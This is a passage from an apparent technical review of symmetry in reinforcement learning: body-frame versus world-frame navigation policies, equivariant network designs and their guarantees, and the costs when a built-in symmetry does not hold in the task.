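| Upstream of it | 55% | 90% |
| Downstream of it | 63% | 47% |
| All points outside it | 58% | 66% |

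To explain the difference, Jiao and colleagues calculated the policy's preferred directions at each place, meaning the headings it steers towards and then holds. Upstream of the target, the world-based policy often had a single preferred direction, which was wrong. The body-frame policy had several, which raised the chance that one was right. A roughly correct heading is enough there because the current carries the swimmer towards the target. Downstream, the swimmer has to swim against the current, and having several preferred directions sent it off course. The vortices also fade with distance, which weakens the gradients that the body-frame policy relies on.

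Jiao and colleagues also note that a body-frame policy receives more varied observations in training. If the target in training always lay roughly in the positive y direction, a target at (−5,0) would be new to the world-based policy. The body-frame policy had already been trained with targets ahead, behind and on both sides, because the swimmer started each episode facing a random direction. Its inputs were therefore more familiar, but this did not guarantee the right action, because the current's relation to the target had changed.

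Withholding still more information had a similar effect. Jiao and colleagues trained a body-frame policy that received the target's direction but not its distance. Inside the training region, it did worse than the matching policy that received both, but outside that region it succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the matching policy.

They also varied the Reynolds number, which rises with the speed of the current and the size of the cylinder and falls with the water's viscosity. Wakes become less stable as it rises. They trained the policies at 400 and ran 198,000 tests at values from 200 to 1,000. The body-frame policies did significantly better at 200 and 300. At higher values, both kinds did worse and the gap shrank. Among policies trained at 1,000 instead, the body-frame ones did better at 600, and both kinds failed at much lower values.

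The world-based policy did better in one transfer, from the simplified vortex model to the full simulation. In the full simulation, the body-frame swimmer often left the wake at the wrong point and missed distant targets, though it could re-enter the wake and try again.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the frame, because only the body-frame policies received gradients. A world-based policy with gradients might also have done better from upstream or at a low Reynolds number. The exception is the rotated wake, where the body-frame policy's result follows from its axes alone.

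### What has to replace the compass

Body axes remove the agent's heading from its observations, but not its motion relative to the ground. The flow velocity in the wake experiments is the water's velocity relative to the fixed cylinder, split into components along and across the swimmer. A sensor carried along by the water would not measure this. In the simulation, the swimmer's velocity over the ground is the flow's velocity plus 0.8 in the direction it faces, so the water always passes it at 0.8 from straight ahead. As Mecanna and colleagues note, an agent drifting with a flow can measure only the flow's gradients. The swimmer would have to obtain the flow velocity another way, perhaps by tracking how the target's position changes. The policy is thus guaranteed to be invariant to rotations but not to boosts.

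The same point helps to explain why a real robotic fish could reach its target without measuring flow gradients. In *Egocentric Station Holding of Robotic Fish in Unknown Turbulent Background Flow*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to swim to a point and stay there. The policy received the target's position, the fish's velocity and the state of its joints, all in body axes, but no measurement of the flow. The direction of the current varied at random during training. In a tank, the fish reached the target in all 72 trials, which covered three current speeds and eight target directions.

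Lin and colleagues present this as evidence that body-frame feedback is enough without flow sensing. But a camera above the tank measured the fish's velocity relative to the ground, which indirectly provides information about the flow. If the fish swims as usual but moves more slowly than it would in still water, the difference reveals the current. The flow was also nearly uniform, and the fish did not have to find a slower path through it, so sensing flow gradients would have helped less. The trials cannot show how much the body axes contributed because they did not include a world-frame version of the same policy for comparison.

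An agent can measure gradients with sensors on its own body. Gunnarson (2024) built a palm-sized underwater robot that used pressure sensors to detect gradients in the average flow, and it found turbulent plumes in a tank at more than twice the rate of random search. Young zebrafish seem to combine gradients with memory. According to Oteiza et al. (2017), they sense the local rotation of the water and infer the current's direction from how that rotation changes after each burst of swimming.

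Memory can also replace a gradient sensor. In *Learning to Navigate in Chemical Fields Without A Map*, a simulated microswimmer compares the concentration of a chemical at two moments. To do this, it must also measure how it has moved and turned in between.

In the wake, the body-frame policies also took longer to train and varied slightly more between runs, although they reached equally high rewards. Inside the training region, the world-frame swimmer reached the target about 8 per cent faster. World-frame observations are therefore more efficient in a canal whose current always runs the same way.

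The compass loses most of this advantage if the current can come from any direction. Jiao and colleagues did not report training a world-based swimmer on wakes that point in different directions. Such a swimmer could no longer tell from its heading which way was upstream, so without memory it would probably need gradients too. It would still have to learn from experience the rotational symmetry that body axes provide from the start.

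## How symmetry is built into a policy and what it guarantees

The swimmers' policies had rotational symmetry because their inputs were expressed in body axes. A designer can also build symmetry into the network, so that it holds for every setting of the weights. This excludes every policy that lacks the symmetry, but a symmetric task always has at least one optimal policy that has it.

### Why a symmetric task has an equivariant optimal policy

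The proof follows value iteration, a standard procedure for computing the optimal Q. Value iteration starts with Q₀ = 0 for every state and action and then repeats the update

Qₖ₊₁(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s,a,s′) Vₖ(s′),  where Vₖ(s) = maxₐ Qₖ(s,a).

Q₀ is invariant because it is zero everywhere. Suppose Qₖ is invariant, meaning Qₖ(gs,ga) = Qₖ(s,a) for every g in the group.

1. As a runs through all the actions, so does ga. Therefore Vₖ(gs) = maxₐ Qₖ(gs,ga) = maxₐ Qₖ(s,a) = Vₖ(s).
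2. As s′ runs through all the states, so does gs′. The update at the transformed pair is therefore Qₖ₊₁(gs,ga) = R(gs,ga) + γ Σₛ′ P(gs,ga,gs′) Vₖ(gs′).
3. Because the task is symmetric, R(gs,ga) equals R(s,a) and P(gs,ga,gs′) equals P(s,a,s′). By step 1, Vₖ(gs′) equals Vₖ(s′). The right-hand side is therefore Qₖ₊₁(s,a).

Every Qₖ is therefore invariant, and so is the optimal Q they converge to. *Can Euclidean Symmetry be Leveraged in Reinforcement Learning and Planning?* (Zhao, Howell and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding property of the update for changes of reference frame, including rotations, reflections and translations.

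The optimal actions therefore transform with the state, so a policy that picks uniformly at random among them is both optimal and equivariant. Equivariance sometimes requires this randomness. On the five-by-five grid with its goal at the centre, reflection in the diagonal leaves the cell (1,1) in place but swaps "left" and "down". An equivariant policy must give these two moves the same probability there, so a policy that always makes the same move in that cell cannot be equivariant under all eight symmetries.

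*Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (Yu and Lee, 2025) proves the result for drones by contradiction. If the best flight from s, once rotated, were not the best flight from gs, some other flight from gs would be better. Rotating that flight back would give a flight from s that is better than the best one, which is impossible. Like the salamander paper, it concludes that the optimal policy itself is equivariant, which is certain only when no actions tie for best.

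### Merging symmetric states and actions

Since all the states in an orbit have the same optimal value, an agent can solve a smaller problem and translate the answer back. Ravindran and Barto formalised this with the MDP homomorphism, a map from one Markov decision process to a smaller one that preserves rewards and transition probabilities. One part of the map, σ, merges states. The other part, αₛ, translates actions and may differ from state to state. Van der Pol and colleagues write the two conditions as follows, with bars marking the smaller problem:

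R̄(σ(s), αₛ(a)) = R(s,a)

P̄(σ(s), αₛ(a), σ(s′)) = the sum of P(s,a,s″) over all s″ with σ(s″) = σ(s′).

On the grid, the cell (2,1) can represent its whole orbit. Swapping the coordinates of (−1,2) and then reversing the sign of the second gives (2,1). The same transformation turns "right" into "down", so moving right from (−1,2) is equivalent to moving down from (2,1). The first move reaches (0,2) and the second reaches (2,0), which are in the same orbit.

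Leaving out the goal, the grid has 24 cells with four moves each, or 96 state-action pairs. The merged problem has 14 pairs. Once the agent has solved the merged problem, it can choose a move at (−1,2) by looking up the best move for (2,1) and converting it back. Van der Pol and colleagues call this lifting and show that a lifted policy is always equivariant.

The number of merged pairs also indicates how much experience the symmetry saves. Cioba and colleagues analyse a version of Q-learning that updates every pair in an orbit after each experience. They bound its regret, the total reward lost during training compared with an optimal policy. Their bound grows with the square root of the number of merged pairs, rather than the square root of the number of all pairs as usual. On the grid, this multiplies the bound by √(14/96), or about 0.38.

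Mazouz and colleagues give a more optimistic bound on the number of poor training episodes, which they divide by the product of the orbit sizes of the states, the actions and the possible next states. On the grid, the cell (2,1) has an orbit of eight and the actions have an orbit of four, so these two factors alone would divide the bound by 32. But a group of eight transformations can merge at most eight state-action pairs. Only one of the eight takes (−1,2) to (2,1), so none is left to merge the four moves at (2,1). The product therefore counts the same symmetry more than once, and the number of merged pairs is a safer guide.

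### Sharing weights

CartPole shows how a network can share weights between mirrored situations. Reflection turns the state s into −s and swaps the two pushes. Suppose that a single network f gives "push left" the score f(s) and "push right" the score f(−s), and that the policy converts these scores to probabilities:

π(left|s) = exp f(s) / (exp f(s) + exp f(−s)).

If f(s) = 2.0 and f(−s) = 0.5, the policy pushes left at s with probability 0.82. In the mirrored state −s, "left" scores 0.5 and "right" scores 2.0, so the policy pushes right with the same probability.

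This symmetry holds for any f, including an untrained network with random weights. If the policy wrongly favours pushing left at s, it wrongly favours pushing right at −s by the same amount. When the cart is centred, the pole is upright and both are at rest, s equals −s, so each push has probability 0.5.

The MDP homomorphic networks of van der Pol and colleagues share weights within every layer. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. If L_g is the matrix that transforms the input and K_g the matrix that transforms the output, the layer is equivariant when K_g W = W L_g for every g. Averaging turns any W into one that satisfies this equation:

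S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ_g K_g⁻¹ W L_g,

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group.

Suppose a layer receives only the pole's angle, with a weight of 3 for "left" and 1 for "right". Reflecting the input and swapping the outputs gives weights of −1 and −3. Averaging these with the original weights gives 1 and −1. An angle of 2 now gives scores of 2 for "left" and −2 for "right", and an angle of −2 swaps those scores. Training can still change the size of the weights, but they must remain opposites, so the layer has one free weight instead of two.

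Most networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a function would break a symmetry that flips the signs of hidden units, because it leaves 3 unchanged but turns −3 into 0. Van der Pol and colleagues avoid this by making the group swap hidden units instead. Applying the same function to every unit and then swapping them gives the same result as swapping them first, so a stack of such layers is equivariant. Their networks learned faster than ordinary ones on CartPole, a grid world and Pong.

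A larger symmetry group can work worse than a smaller one. Wang and colleagues compared five groups on simulated robot-arm tasks. Networks with reflections and 90-degree rotations learned better than networks with the full continuous group, although the continuous group matches the tasks more closely. They suspect the difference comes from the hidden layers, which can keep a separate copy of a feature for every transformation when the group is finite. This suits the usual nonlinear functions.

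### Averaging over the group

A designer can also make an existing policy equivariant without changing the network. The agent gives the network every transformed version of its observation, transforms each answer back, and averages:

π_G(s) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹π(gs).

The averaged policy π_G is equivariant. At a transformed state hs, each term in the average is g⁻¹π(ghs). If k = gh, then g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹ and the term is hk⁻¹π(ks). As g runs through the group, so does k, so the average is hπ_G(s).

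van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, study this average for the reflection of simulated walking robots. They prove that it turns any policy into an equivariant one and leaves equivariant policies unchanged. They also prove that the set of equivariant policies is no more complex than the set of all policies, which is consistent with faster learning but does not prove it. Their own algorithm does not average the policy. It adds a penalty for asymmetric behaviour during training, which encourages symmetry but does not guarantee it.

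Averaging takes a lot of compute because the network has to run once for every transformation in the group. Averaging actions can also produce a bad action from good ones. Suppose a robot faces a pillar and its policy steers 30 degrees to the left in both the original and mirrored views. Reflecting the second action back gives 30 degrees to the right, and the average sends the robot straight into the pillar. Averaging probabilities is safer, because the robot would go left or right with equal probability.

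Some policies choose an action by scoring a random sample of candidates, and this can break the symmetry even when the score is invariant. For example, if the sample contains only "up" and "right", the policy can choose "up" in one scene but cannot choose "left" when the scene is rotated 90° anticlockwise. *Equivariant Action Sampling for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Zhao, Howell and colleagues, 2024) solves this by adding every transformed copy of each candidate to the sample. The set of candidates is then symmetric whatever the size of the original sample, so the chosen action rotates with the scene.

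### Turning every input to a standard pose

A third method picks one state in each orbit as the standard, or canonical, pose. Let h(s) be the transformation that takes s to this pose, and let π₀ be an ordinary network. The policy is

π(s) = h(s)⁻¹ π₀(h(s)s).

If the scene changes from s to gs, the network receives the same input as before. The transformation back to the real scene now includes g, so the action becomes gπ(s).

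In CartPole, a program could reflect the state whenever the pole leans left, so the network would learn only about poles that lean right. Whenever the program had reflected the state, it would also swap left and right in the network's chosen action. The network runs once per step and can have any design. The player-anchored coordinates in Tag and the swimmers' body axes are examples of this method.

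Choosing the pose consistently is difficult. Suppose the cart is moving right at 1 metre per second and the pole leans 0.1 degrees to the right. The network receives both numbers unchanged. If a small sensor error makes the pole appear to lean 0.1 degrees to the left, the program reflects the state, and the network receives a cart moving left at the same speed. Unless the network has learned to give opposite answers to these two inputs, the error reverses the push. When a state is itself symmetric, no rule can pick a single transformation, as with the stationary swarm robots, which had no direction of motion to define their axes.

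### What the guarantee covers

If a task is symmetric under a group and a policy is exactly equivariant under it, the policy's expected return is the same from every state in an orbit:

V_π(gs) = V_π(s).

Cioba and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the end of an episode. It also follows from pairing each possible path with its transformed copy, which is equally probable and earns the same reward. Returns from individual episodes can still differ by chance, and the shared expected return may be low.

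The guarantee does not extend to changes outside the group. If a CartPole policy also receives the pole's mass m, reflection turns (s,m) into (−s,m), so equivariance does not relate states with different masses. A policy could balance light poles perfectly and drop every heavy one while remaining equivariant. The guarantee does not cover new lighting or new layouts either. Yu and Lee built rotational symmetry into their drone policies, but they still varied the drone's mass, arm length and other physical properties by up to 10 per cent during training to prepare the policies for real flight.

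The guarantee covers only the rotations the designer chose, so a network with 90-degree symmetry may respond to a 45-degree turn in any way. Wang and colleagues found that such networks still learned better when also trained on copies of their experience rotated by random angles.

Some tests that involve rotation also fall outside the guarantee. *EquiVLA* (2026) builds rotational symmetry into vision-language-action policies and describes one of its real-robot tasks as the strongest test of rotational generalisation. In this task, the robot must align an I-shaped block, which starts at an arbitrary angle, with a fixed A-shaped block. Turning one block relative to the other changes the layout, so equivariance alone does not guarantee success at every starting angle.

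### Evidence on learning speed and accuracy

Yu and Lee compared ordinary and equivariant networks fairly directly by training drones in simulation with three reinforcement learning algorithms and ten random seeds. The equivariant networks learned faster and reached higher returns with all three algorithms. Yu and Lee tested two designs, one with a single policy for the whole drone and one with a separate policy for yaw, the drone's rotation about its own vertical axis. The table gives average errors when the trained policies flew a real drone around a figure of eight.

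| Design | Network | Position error (cm) | Heading error (degrees) | Angular velocity error (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | Ordinary | 14.63 | 7.15 | 10.28 |
| Single policy | Equivariant | 9.70 | 5.70 | 11.55 |
| Separate yaw policy | Ordinary | 10.95 | 4.46 | 9.59 |
| Separate yaw policy | Equivariant | 8.44 | 4.33 | 12.93 |

On the real drone, symmetry reduced the position error by 34 per cent in the first design and 23 per cent in the second. It increased the error in angular velocity by 12 and 35 per cent respectively, although that error had fallen in simulation. Each policy flew only three real laps, so small differences, such as that between 4.46 and 4.33 degrees, may be due to chance.

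Cioba and colleagues tested symmetry in Frozen Lake, where every episode had a new arrangement of holes. Their method estimates values by comparing each situation with earlier ones, using a measure of similarity k. They made this measure invariant by averaging it over the eight symmetries of the square:

k_G(z,z′) = (1/|G|) Σ_g k(gz,z′).

The invariant version consistently earned more reward than the ordinary one on 40 test layouts over 20 random seeds, though both were still improving after 2,000 episodes. The algorithm becomes too slow for realistic tasks that need more than a few thousand samples, so these results provide little evidence about large networks.

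On real robots, faster learning can make training practical. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained equivariant policies entirely on a robot arm, starting from a few demonstrations. After 45 minutes of training, the arm picked up a block in all 50 test trials. After 2 hours and 40 minutes, it placed a block in a bowl in 46 of 50 trials. Another method, FERM, learned block picking much more slowly, but it also trained its image encoder differently, so symmetry may not explain the whole gap.

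Imitation learning shows a similar pattern. *Efficient Hybrid SE(3)-Equivariant Visuomotor Flow Policy via Spherical Harmonics for Robot Manipulation* (2026) presents E3Flow, a policy with built-in symmetry under rotations and translations in three dimensions. Its average success rate was 53.5 per cent higher than that of DP3, the strongest policy without such symmetry that used 3D input, but only 3.12 per cent higher than that of SDP, another equivariant policy. Most of E3Flow's lead over DP3 therefore did not depend on its particular design. However, a third equivariant policy, EquiBot, did not significantly outperform its counterpart without built-in symmetry, so symmetry alone did not guarantee a significant gain.

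### Orientations missing from training

Faster learning does not show that a policy works in orientations it was not trained on. In the block-pushing experiment described earlier, which tested prediction rather than control, the ordinary network's error grew about sixteenfold in the quadrant opposite its training data, while the equivariant network's error did not change.

The E3Flow experiments also tested control in unfamiliar scenes with the table and objects tilted together, and E3Flow performed best overall. The guarantee does not fully cover this test, because gravity did not tilt with the table. A block on a sloping surface can slide, and a policy that only tilts its usual motion may then miss it. The result suggests that built-in symmetry can help even when the task satisfies it only approximately.

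### Whether scale makes built-in symmetry unnecessary

The main objection to building in symmetry is that a large network can learn it from enough data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found support for this in image-recognition networks. Adding a filter called Blur-Pool reduced the networks' equivariance error, but larger networks, more data and better training methods reduced it much more. One of the networks trained on more data had no explicit incentive to become equivariant.

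Blur-Pool is only a partial fix, however, so the comparison does not show that scale can match a network with exact symmetry. The same study also found that networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and that the gap grew on unfamiliar kinds of image. Exact built-in symmetry does not weaken on unfamiliar images, which matters when a policy is used in a new place.

The robot experiments with moved cameras also provide evidence both for building in symmetry and for learning from data. Large-scale pretraining did not make π0 robust to these moves, but further training on varied scenes made OpenVLA-OFT much more robust without any built-in symmetry, at least to the kinds of camera change in its training. Learning from data has an advantage here because moving a camera is not an exact symmetry of the image.

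The amount of data that symmetry saves depends on the group. For the learning method that Cioba and colleagues tested, symmetry divides the bound on regret by the size of the group, which is eight in Frozen Lake, but the bound still grows at the same rate with the number of episodes. If data is easy to collect, a designer may prefer to collect more of it and keep an ordinary network.

With continuous rotation, the saving can grow with the precision the task requires. A drone that had to learn a separate response for every degree of heading would need to learn 360 cases, while an equivariant policy would need to learn one. In practice the saving is smaller, because networks without built-in symmetry can interpolate between similar headings. Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out that the benefit is also smaller for jointed bodies. Rotational symmetry reduces the number of values needed to describe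 a point moving in a plane from two to one, but for a two-joint arm it reduces them only from six to five.

Built-in symmetry can also slow a policy down. *EfficientFlow* (2025) attributes the slowness of EquiDiff, an earlier equivariant policy, to refining each action over many steps. EfficientFlow reports higher success with only a few steps, so part of the slowness came from how EquiDiff generated actions, not from symmetry itself. Even so, DP3 was the fastest policy in the E3Flow comparison. Comparisons that match only the number of demonstrations can therefore favour equivariant policies, because an ordinary policy could use the same computing time to run a larger network.

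A more decisive experiment would train the same large policy with and without built-in symmetry, using equal compute and increasing amounts of data, and then test both versions on orientations withheld from training. On present evidence, the case for building in symmetry is strongest when the symmetry is exact and robot data is expensive, as with a drone that may face any direction.

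## What happens when the built-in symmetry does not hold in the task

Few tasks are as symmetric as a drone's flight in open air. A room may have an obstacle on one side, a camera may view a table from an angle, and gravity pulls in only one direction. A network with built-in symmetry still treats such a task as symmetric, because the symmetry holds for every setting of the weights and training cannot remove it. This mismatch can help, harm or make no difference, depending on which situations the agent encounters.

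### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, distinguish three cases. Let f(x) be the right output for an input x. For any input x that occurs and any transformation g in the group, the equivariance is

correct if gx also occurs and f(gx) = g f(x),

incorrect if gx also occurs but f(gx) ≠ g f(x),

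extrinsic if gx never occurs.

A network might be built to give a digit the same label whether its image is upright or upside down. This symmetry is correct for a 0, which remains a 0, and incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. It is extrinsic for a 4, because upside-down 4s do not occur in the data.

On the five-by-five grid, a policy's equivariance under quarter turns can be correct, incorrect or extrinsic, depending on the task. It is correct when the goal is at the centre, and incorrect when the goal is in the corner (2,2) and the state contains only the agent's position. It is extrinsic if the goal is in that corner but every episode starts at (1,1) and the agent never leaves the four cells nearest the goal, because any rotation then takes those cells to a part of the grid the agent never visits. One task can mix the three cases, which is why Wang and colleagues define them for each pair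 of input and transformation.

Correct equivariance does not reduce accuracy if the network is flexible enough to represent the right function. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025), which uses the same three categories, calls this flexibility a realistic assumption because it has been proved for several equivariant designs.

### The price of a wrong symmetry

Suppose an agent is in state s 70 per cent of the time and in gs the other 30 per cent. The right action in s is a. The right action in gs is b, which differs from ga. A deterministic equivariant policy has three options:

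- It takes a in s and therefore ga in gs, and is wrong 30 per cent of the time.
- It takes g⁻¹b in s and therefore b in gs, and is wrong 70 per cent of the time.
- It takes some other action in s and is always wrong.

The policy therefore errs at least 30 per cent of the time, however much data it has. Choosing at random does not lower this error, because a policy that takes a in s with probability q and g⁻¹b otherwise has an error of 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 1. Wang and colleagues prove the general result for classifiers that must give every member of an orbit the same label. The best such classifier chooses each orbit's most common label, and its error is the share of inputs whose label differs from the one chosen for their orbit.

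When actions are continuous, the best equivariant policy can be wrong in both a state s and its transformed version gs. Suppose the correct steering angle is 10 degrees in s and, after translation back to the same frame, −10 degrees in gs. If s has weight 0.7 and gs has weight 0.3, the equivariant policy with the lowest squared error steers at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 degrees in that frame.

Wang and colleagues tested the limit on a simulated robot arm with two tasks, stacking and sorting. Stacking a triangle on a cube is symmetric under a left–right flip, but sorting a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right is not. A flip-equivariant policy cannot distinguish left from right, so it should succeed at sorting at most half the time. If half the episodes are sorting, it can succeed in at most 75 per cent of episodes overall. As the experimenters changed the mix of tasks, the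 equivariant policy's success rate closely followed its limit, while that of an ordinary convolutional network stayed fairly stable.

The limit is exact only if the transformed input occurs. For printed digits, Wang and colleagues calculated a maximum accuracy of 90 per cent for a network with all eight symmetries of the square, but the network reached 92.5 per cent. They suspect that in some fonts a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6, so the network could distinguish them. The ordinary network did better, at 96.6 per cent.

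In reinforcement learning, the 70 and 30 per cent would not stay fixed, because a policy's actions affect which states it reaches. The calculation applies most directly to imitation learning, where the demonstrations fix how often each state occurs.

### When the transformed input never occurs

Extrinsic equivariance sets no minimum error, because it constrains the policy only on inputs that never occur. It can still make the right policy easier or harder to learn.

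Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, found that a built-in symmetry can help even when it does not hold in the task. Their simulated robot arm received images from a camera that viewed the table at an angle. Rotating such an image is different from rotating the objects on the table, because the table also appears tilted. They nevertheless trained a policy equivariant under rotations and reflections of the image, and it outperformed four alternatives on five tasks. When they lowered the camera from directly overhead, the equivariant policy's performance declined, especially between 30 and 15 degrees above the table, while an ordinary network mostly did about as well as before.

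Rotating the images probably helps because it roughly imitates rotating the objects, at least when the camera is high. In a simpler task, judging how far three toy ducks had turned between two images, an ordinary network that also trained on rotated images nearly matched the equivariant one. Image rotations therefore seem to help whether they are built into the architecture or added to the training data.

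Wang and colleagues made the same symmetry incorrect by randomly reflecting the robot's camera image at every step while leaving the correct action unchanged. An image and its reflection therefore required the same action, but the equivariant policy had to reflect its action whenever the image was reflected. It barely learned, while the ordinary network still learned a useful policy.

Extrinsic equivariance does harm when it prevents a policy from using an easy cue. In Wang and colleagues' 2023 study, the robot again had to push the cube left and the triangle right, but now five shades of grey appeared only on the left side of the workspace and five only on the right, alternating in order of brightness. Flipping an image puts the shades on the wrong sides, producing an image that never occurs in the task, so the equivariance is extrinsic and a perfect equivariant policy exists. But that policy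 must learn which shades belong on which side, whereas an ordinary network can use position directly. The equivariant policy succeeded 71.5 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 99.5 per cent.

### How one wall distorts values elsewhere

A symmetry that fails in one place can also cause errors where it holds, because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it. For example, the earlier grid with the goal at the centre could have a wall between (1,0) and the goal. An agent that walks into the wall stays where it is, and the state does not include the wall.

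Chang and colleagues, who study partial symmetry, analyse such cases by averaging the true rewards and transitions over the group, which gives a symmetric problem that approximates the real one. Here, moving towards the goal works from three of the four adjacent cells, so in the averaged problem it works with probability 0.75 from each. The value V of these cells satisfies V = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.9V, which gives V ≈ 0.97.

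| Cell | True value | Value in the averaged problem |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1), with a clear path to the goal | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| (1,0), behind the wall | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| (2,0), one cell farther out | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The wall doesn't block any move from (2,0), but the value there is still wrong because the shortest route appears to lead through (1,0). A strictly equivariant policy that moves the agent into the goal from (0,1) must also move it into the wall from (1,0). If the policy is deterministic, the agent stays at (1,0) forever.

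Chang and colleagues bound how large such errors can become. Let D be the largest difference between the optimal Q-values of the real and averaged problems, and δ the largest error that the averaging adds in one update. An update multiplies the existing difference by at most γ and adds at most δ, so

D ≤ γD + δ, and therefore D ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the error can reach ten times δ. This bound is a worst case and can be very loose. The formula for δ allows for rewards at every step, so the bound on the error for this grid is about 142, while the largest actual error is about 0.24.

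### Applying the symmetry only where it holds

Partially equivariant reinforcement learning, the method that Chang and colleagues propose, trains an equivariant network and an ordinary one and chooses between them for each state and action:

Q(s,a) = (1 − λ(s,a)) Q_E(s,a) + λ(s,a) Q_N(s,a).

Q_E is the equivariant estimate and Q_N is the ordinary one. The gate λ is 0 where the symmetry seems to hold and 1 where it seems to fail. If λ is 1 everywhere the symmetry fails, the bound on the error falls to zero.

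The method trains the gate using two more networks that predict the next state, one equivariant and one ordinary. In the example with the wall, the ordinary predictor can learn that moving left from (1,0) leaves the agent in place. The equivariant predictor must make matching predictions at all four cells next to the goal, so their predictions differ. The method labels unusually large differences as broken symmetry and trains the gate to predict these labels. The policy has its own gate, which switches to the ordinary network if any action in the current state seems to break the symmetry.

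Approximately equivariant methods instead relax the symmetry everywhere. One of them, residual pathway priors, combines equivariant and unconstrained features within each linear layer. In the CartPole layer from the previous section, symmetry forced the weights for "left" and "right" to be opposites, such as 1 and −1. Adding unconstrained weights of 0.2 and 0.1 would give 1.2 and −0.9, which are nearly opposite. The network can depart from the symmetry where necessary, but it also uses the relaxed layer in states where exact symmetry would have been correct.

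Chang and colleagues compared the methods in a grid world whose state contained the positions of the agent and the goal but not of the obstacles. With no obstacles, the gate stayed near zero and the partially equivariant agent matched the strictly equivariant one. As the number of obstacles grew, the strictly equivariant agent got worse much faster than the others. The approximately equivariant agents did only slightly better than an ordinary one. The partially equivariant agent did best, and its lead grew with the number of obstacles.

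It also did best when half the obstacles became passable but carried a penalty, which breaks the symmetry of the rewards without affecting movement. In a version with 40 obstacles and random slips, the strictly equivariant agent recovered somewhat because slipping sometimes carried it past an obstacle.

The results on simulated robots were more mixed:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Partial learned fastest, but ordinary finished slightly higher |
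| Ant, a four-legged robot | Partial learned fastest and finished highest |
| Swimmer, with nearly exact symmetry | Strict and one approximate method finished highest |
| Fetch Reach, an arm reaching for a point | Partial, strict and one approximate method did about equally well |
| UR5e Reach, an arm reaching for a position and orientation | Partial finished highest; strict and one approximate method became unstable or collapsed |

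The method is therefore most useful when the symmetry holds in some places and fails in others. In a separate test on Fetch Reach, a fixed half-and-half mixture of the two networks did about as well as the learned gate, so the gate's choices may not matter much on easier tasks.

The extra networks increase training time, and the designer has to estimate roughly how common violations are to set the gate's threshold. The gate also learns from past experience, so if someone added an obstacle after training and the state did not include it, nothing would trigger the gate to switch.

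### Learning how the symmetry acts on images

When the camera is tilted, the physical task may still be symmetric, but rotating the image does not represent that symmetry correctly. *MIRROR* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead learns from recorded robot data how each rotation of the task changes the image and the robot's command. The designer still chooses the symmetry group, in this case rotations in the plane of the table.

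MIRROR first compresses each image into a short list of numbers. One network maps this list to a space where rotations act as fixed matrices, and another maps the result back. A similar pair of networks does this for commands. During training, another network is trained to distinguish real transitions from transformed ones, while the transformations are adjusted to make this harder. Each transition includes the image, command, next image and reward, so the transformed command must fit the change between the two images.

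The learned transformations must also combine like rotations, and being reversible does not guarantee this. For example, the rule "add sin θ" leaves a number unchanged at θ = 0, and applying −θ undoes θ, but two quarter turns add 2 while a half turn adds 0. MIRROR therefore penalises any difference between two successive transformations and the single transformation that should equal them.

Liu and colleagues used the learned transformations to average an imitation policy over 16 rotations, as described earlier. The table gives success rates in per cent for four simulated tasks. The hand-designed symmetry follows Wang and colleagues (2022), and SymGAN and LaLiGAN are earlier methods for discovering symmetries, adapted to this setting.

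| Policy | Opening a drawer | Closing a drawer | Dropping a cube | Lifting a hammer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 71.4 | 88.1 | 80.6 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| Averaged, hand-designed symmetry | 64.7 | 86.4 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 79.3 |
| Averaged, SymGAN | 66.3 | 85.8 | 81.9 | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| Averaged, LaLiGAN | 65.3 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 61.3 | 71.2 |
| Averaged, MIRROR | 71.7 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 85.1 |

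Nearly all of MIRROR's gain comes from two tasks, dropping the cube and lifting the hammer. The hand-designed symmetry lowered the average by only 1.2 points and did slightly better than plain imitation on those two tasks, so this result is weak evidence that such symmetry is harmful. It does show that the benefits found in 2022 are not universal. The 2022 experiments used reinforcement learning with equivariant networks and images that included depth, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged imitation policies that received ordinary colour images. The evidence of harm is clearer for the two earlier discovery methods, because averaging over their less consistent transformations lowered success by more than nine points.

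MIRROR can recover only symmetries that appear in its data. If every recorded scene has the same orientation, the learned transformations may leave everything unchanged. The method therefore does not guarantee robustness to orientations missing from training.

### Gravity and the choice of a smaller group

Gravity affects a walking robot in every state, so a gate that switched off the symmetry wherever gravity mattered would switch it off almost everywhere. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method then offers little benefit over ordinary reinforcement learning. It is better to choose a smaller symmetry group that gravity does not break.

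Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Subequivariant Graph Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments*, do this for simulated walkers. If **g** is the gravity vector, their group contains every rotation or reflection O that satisfies

O**g** = **g**.

These are the rotations about the vertical and the reflections in vertical planes, but not tilts. Equivariance under this smaller group is called subequivariance.

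The network receives gravity as a vector alongside the positions and velocities of the robot's limbs. It computes weights from the dot products between all these vectors and outputs a weighted sum of the vectors. Turning the robot about the vertical leaves the dot products unchanged and rotates the output. Tilting the robot changes the dot products that involve gravity, so the network can respond differently. For example, a horizontal leg has a dot product of zero with gravity, while a leg pointing down has a positive one. The leg's length is the same in both cases, so the network could not use length alone to tell them apart.

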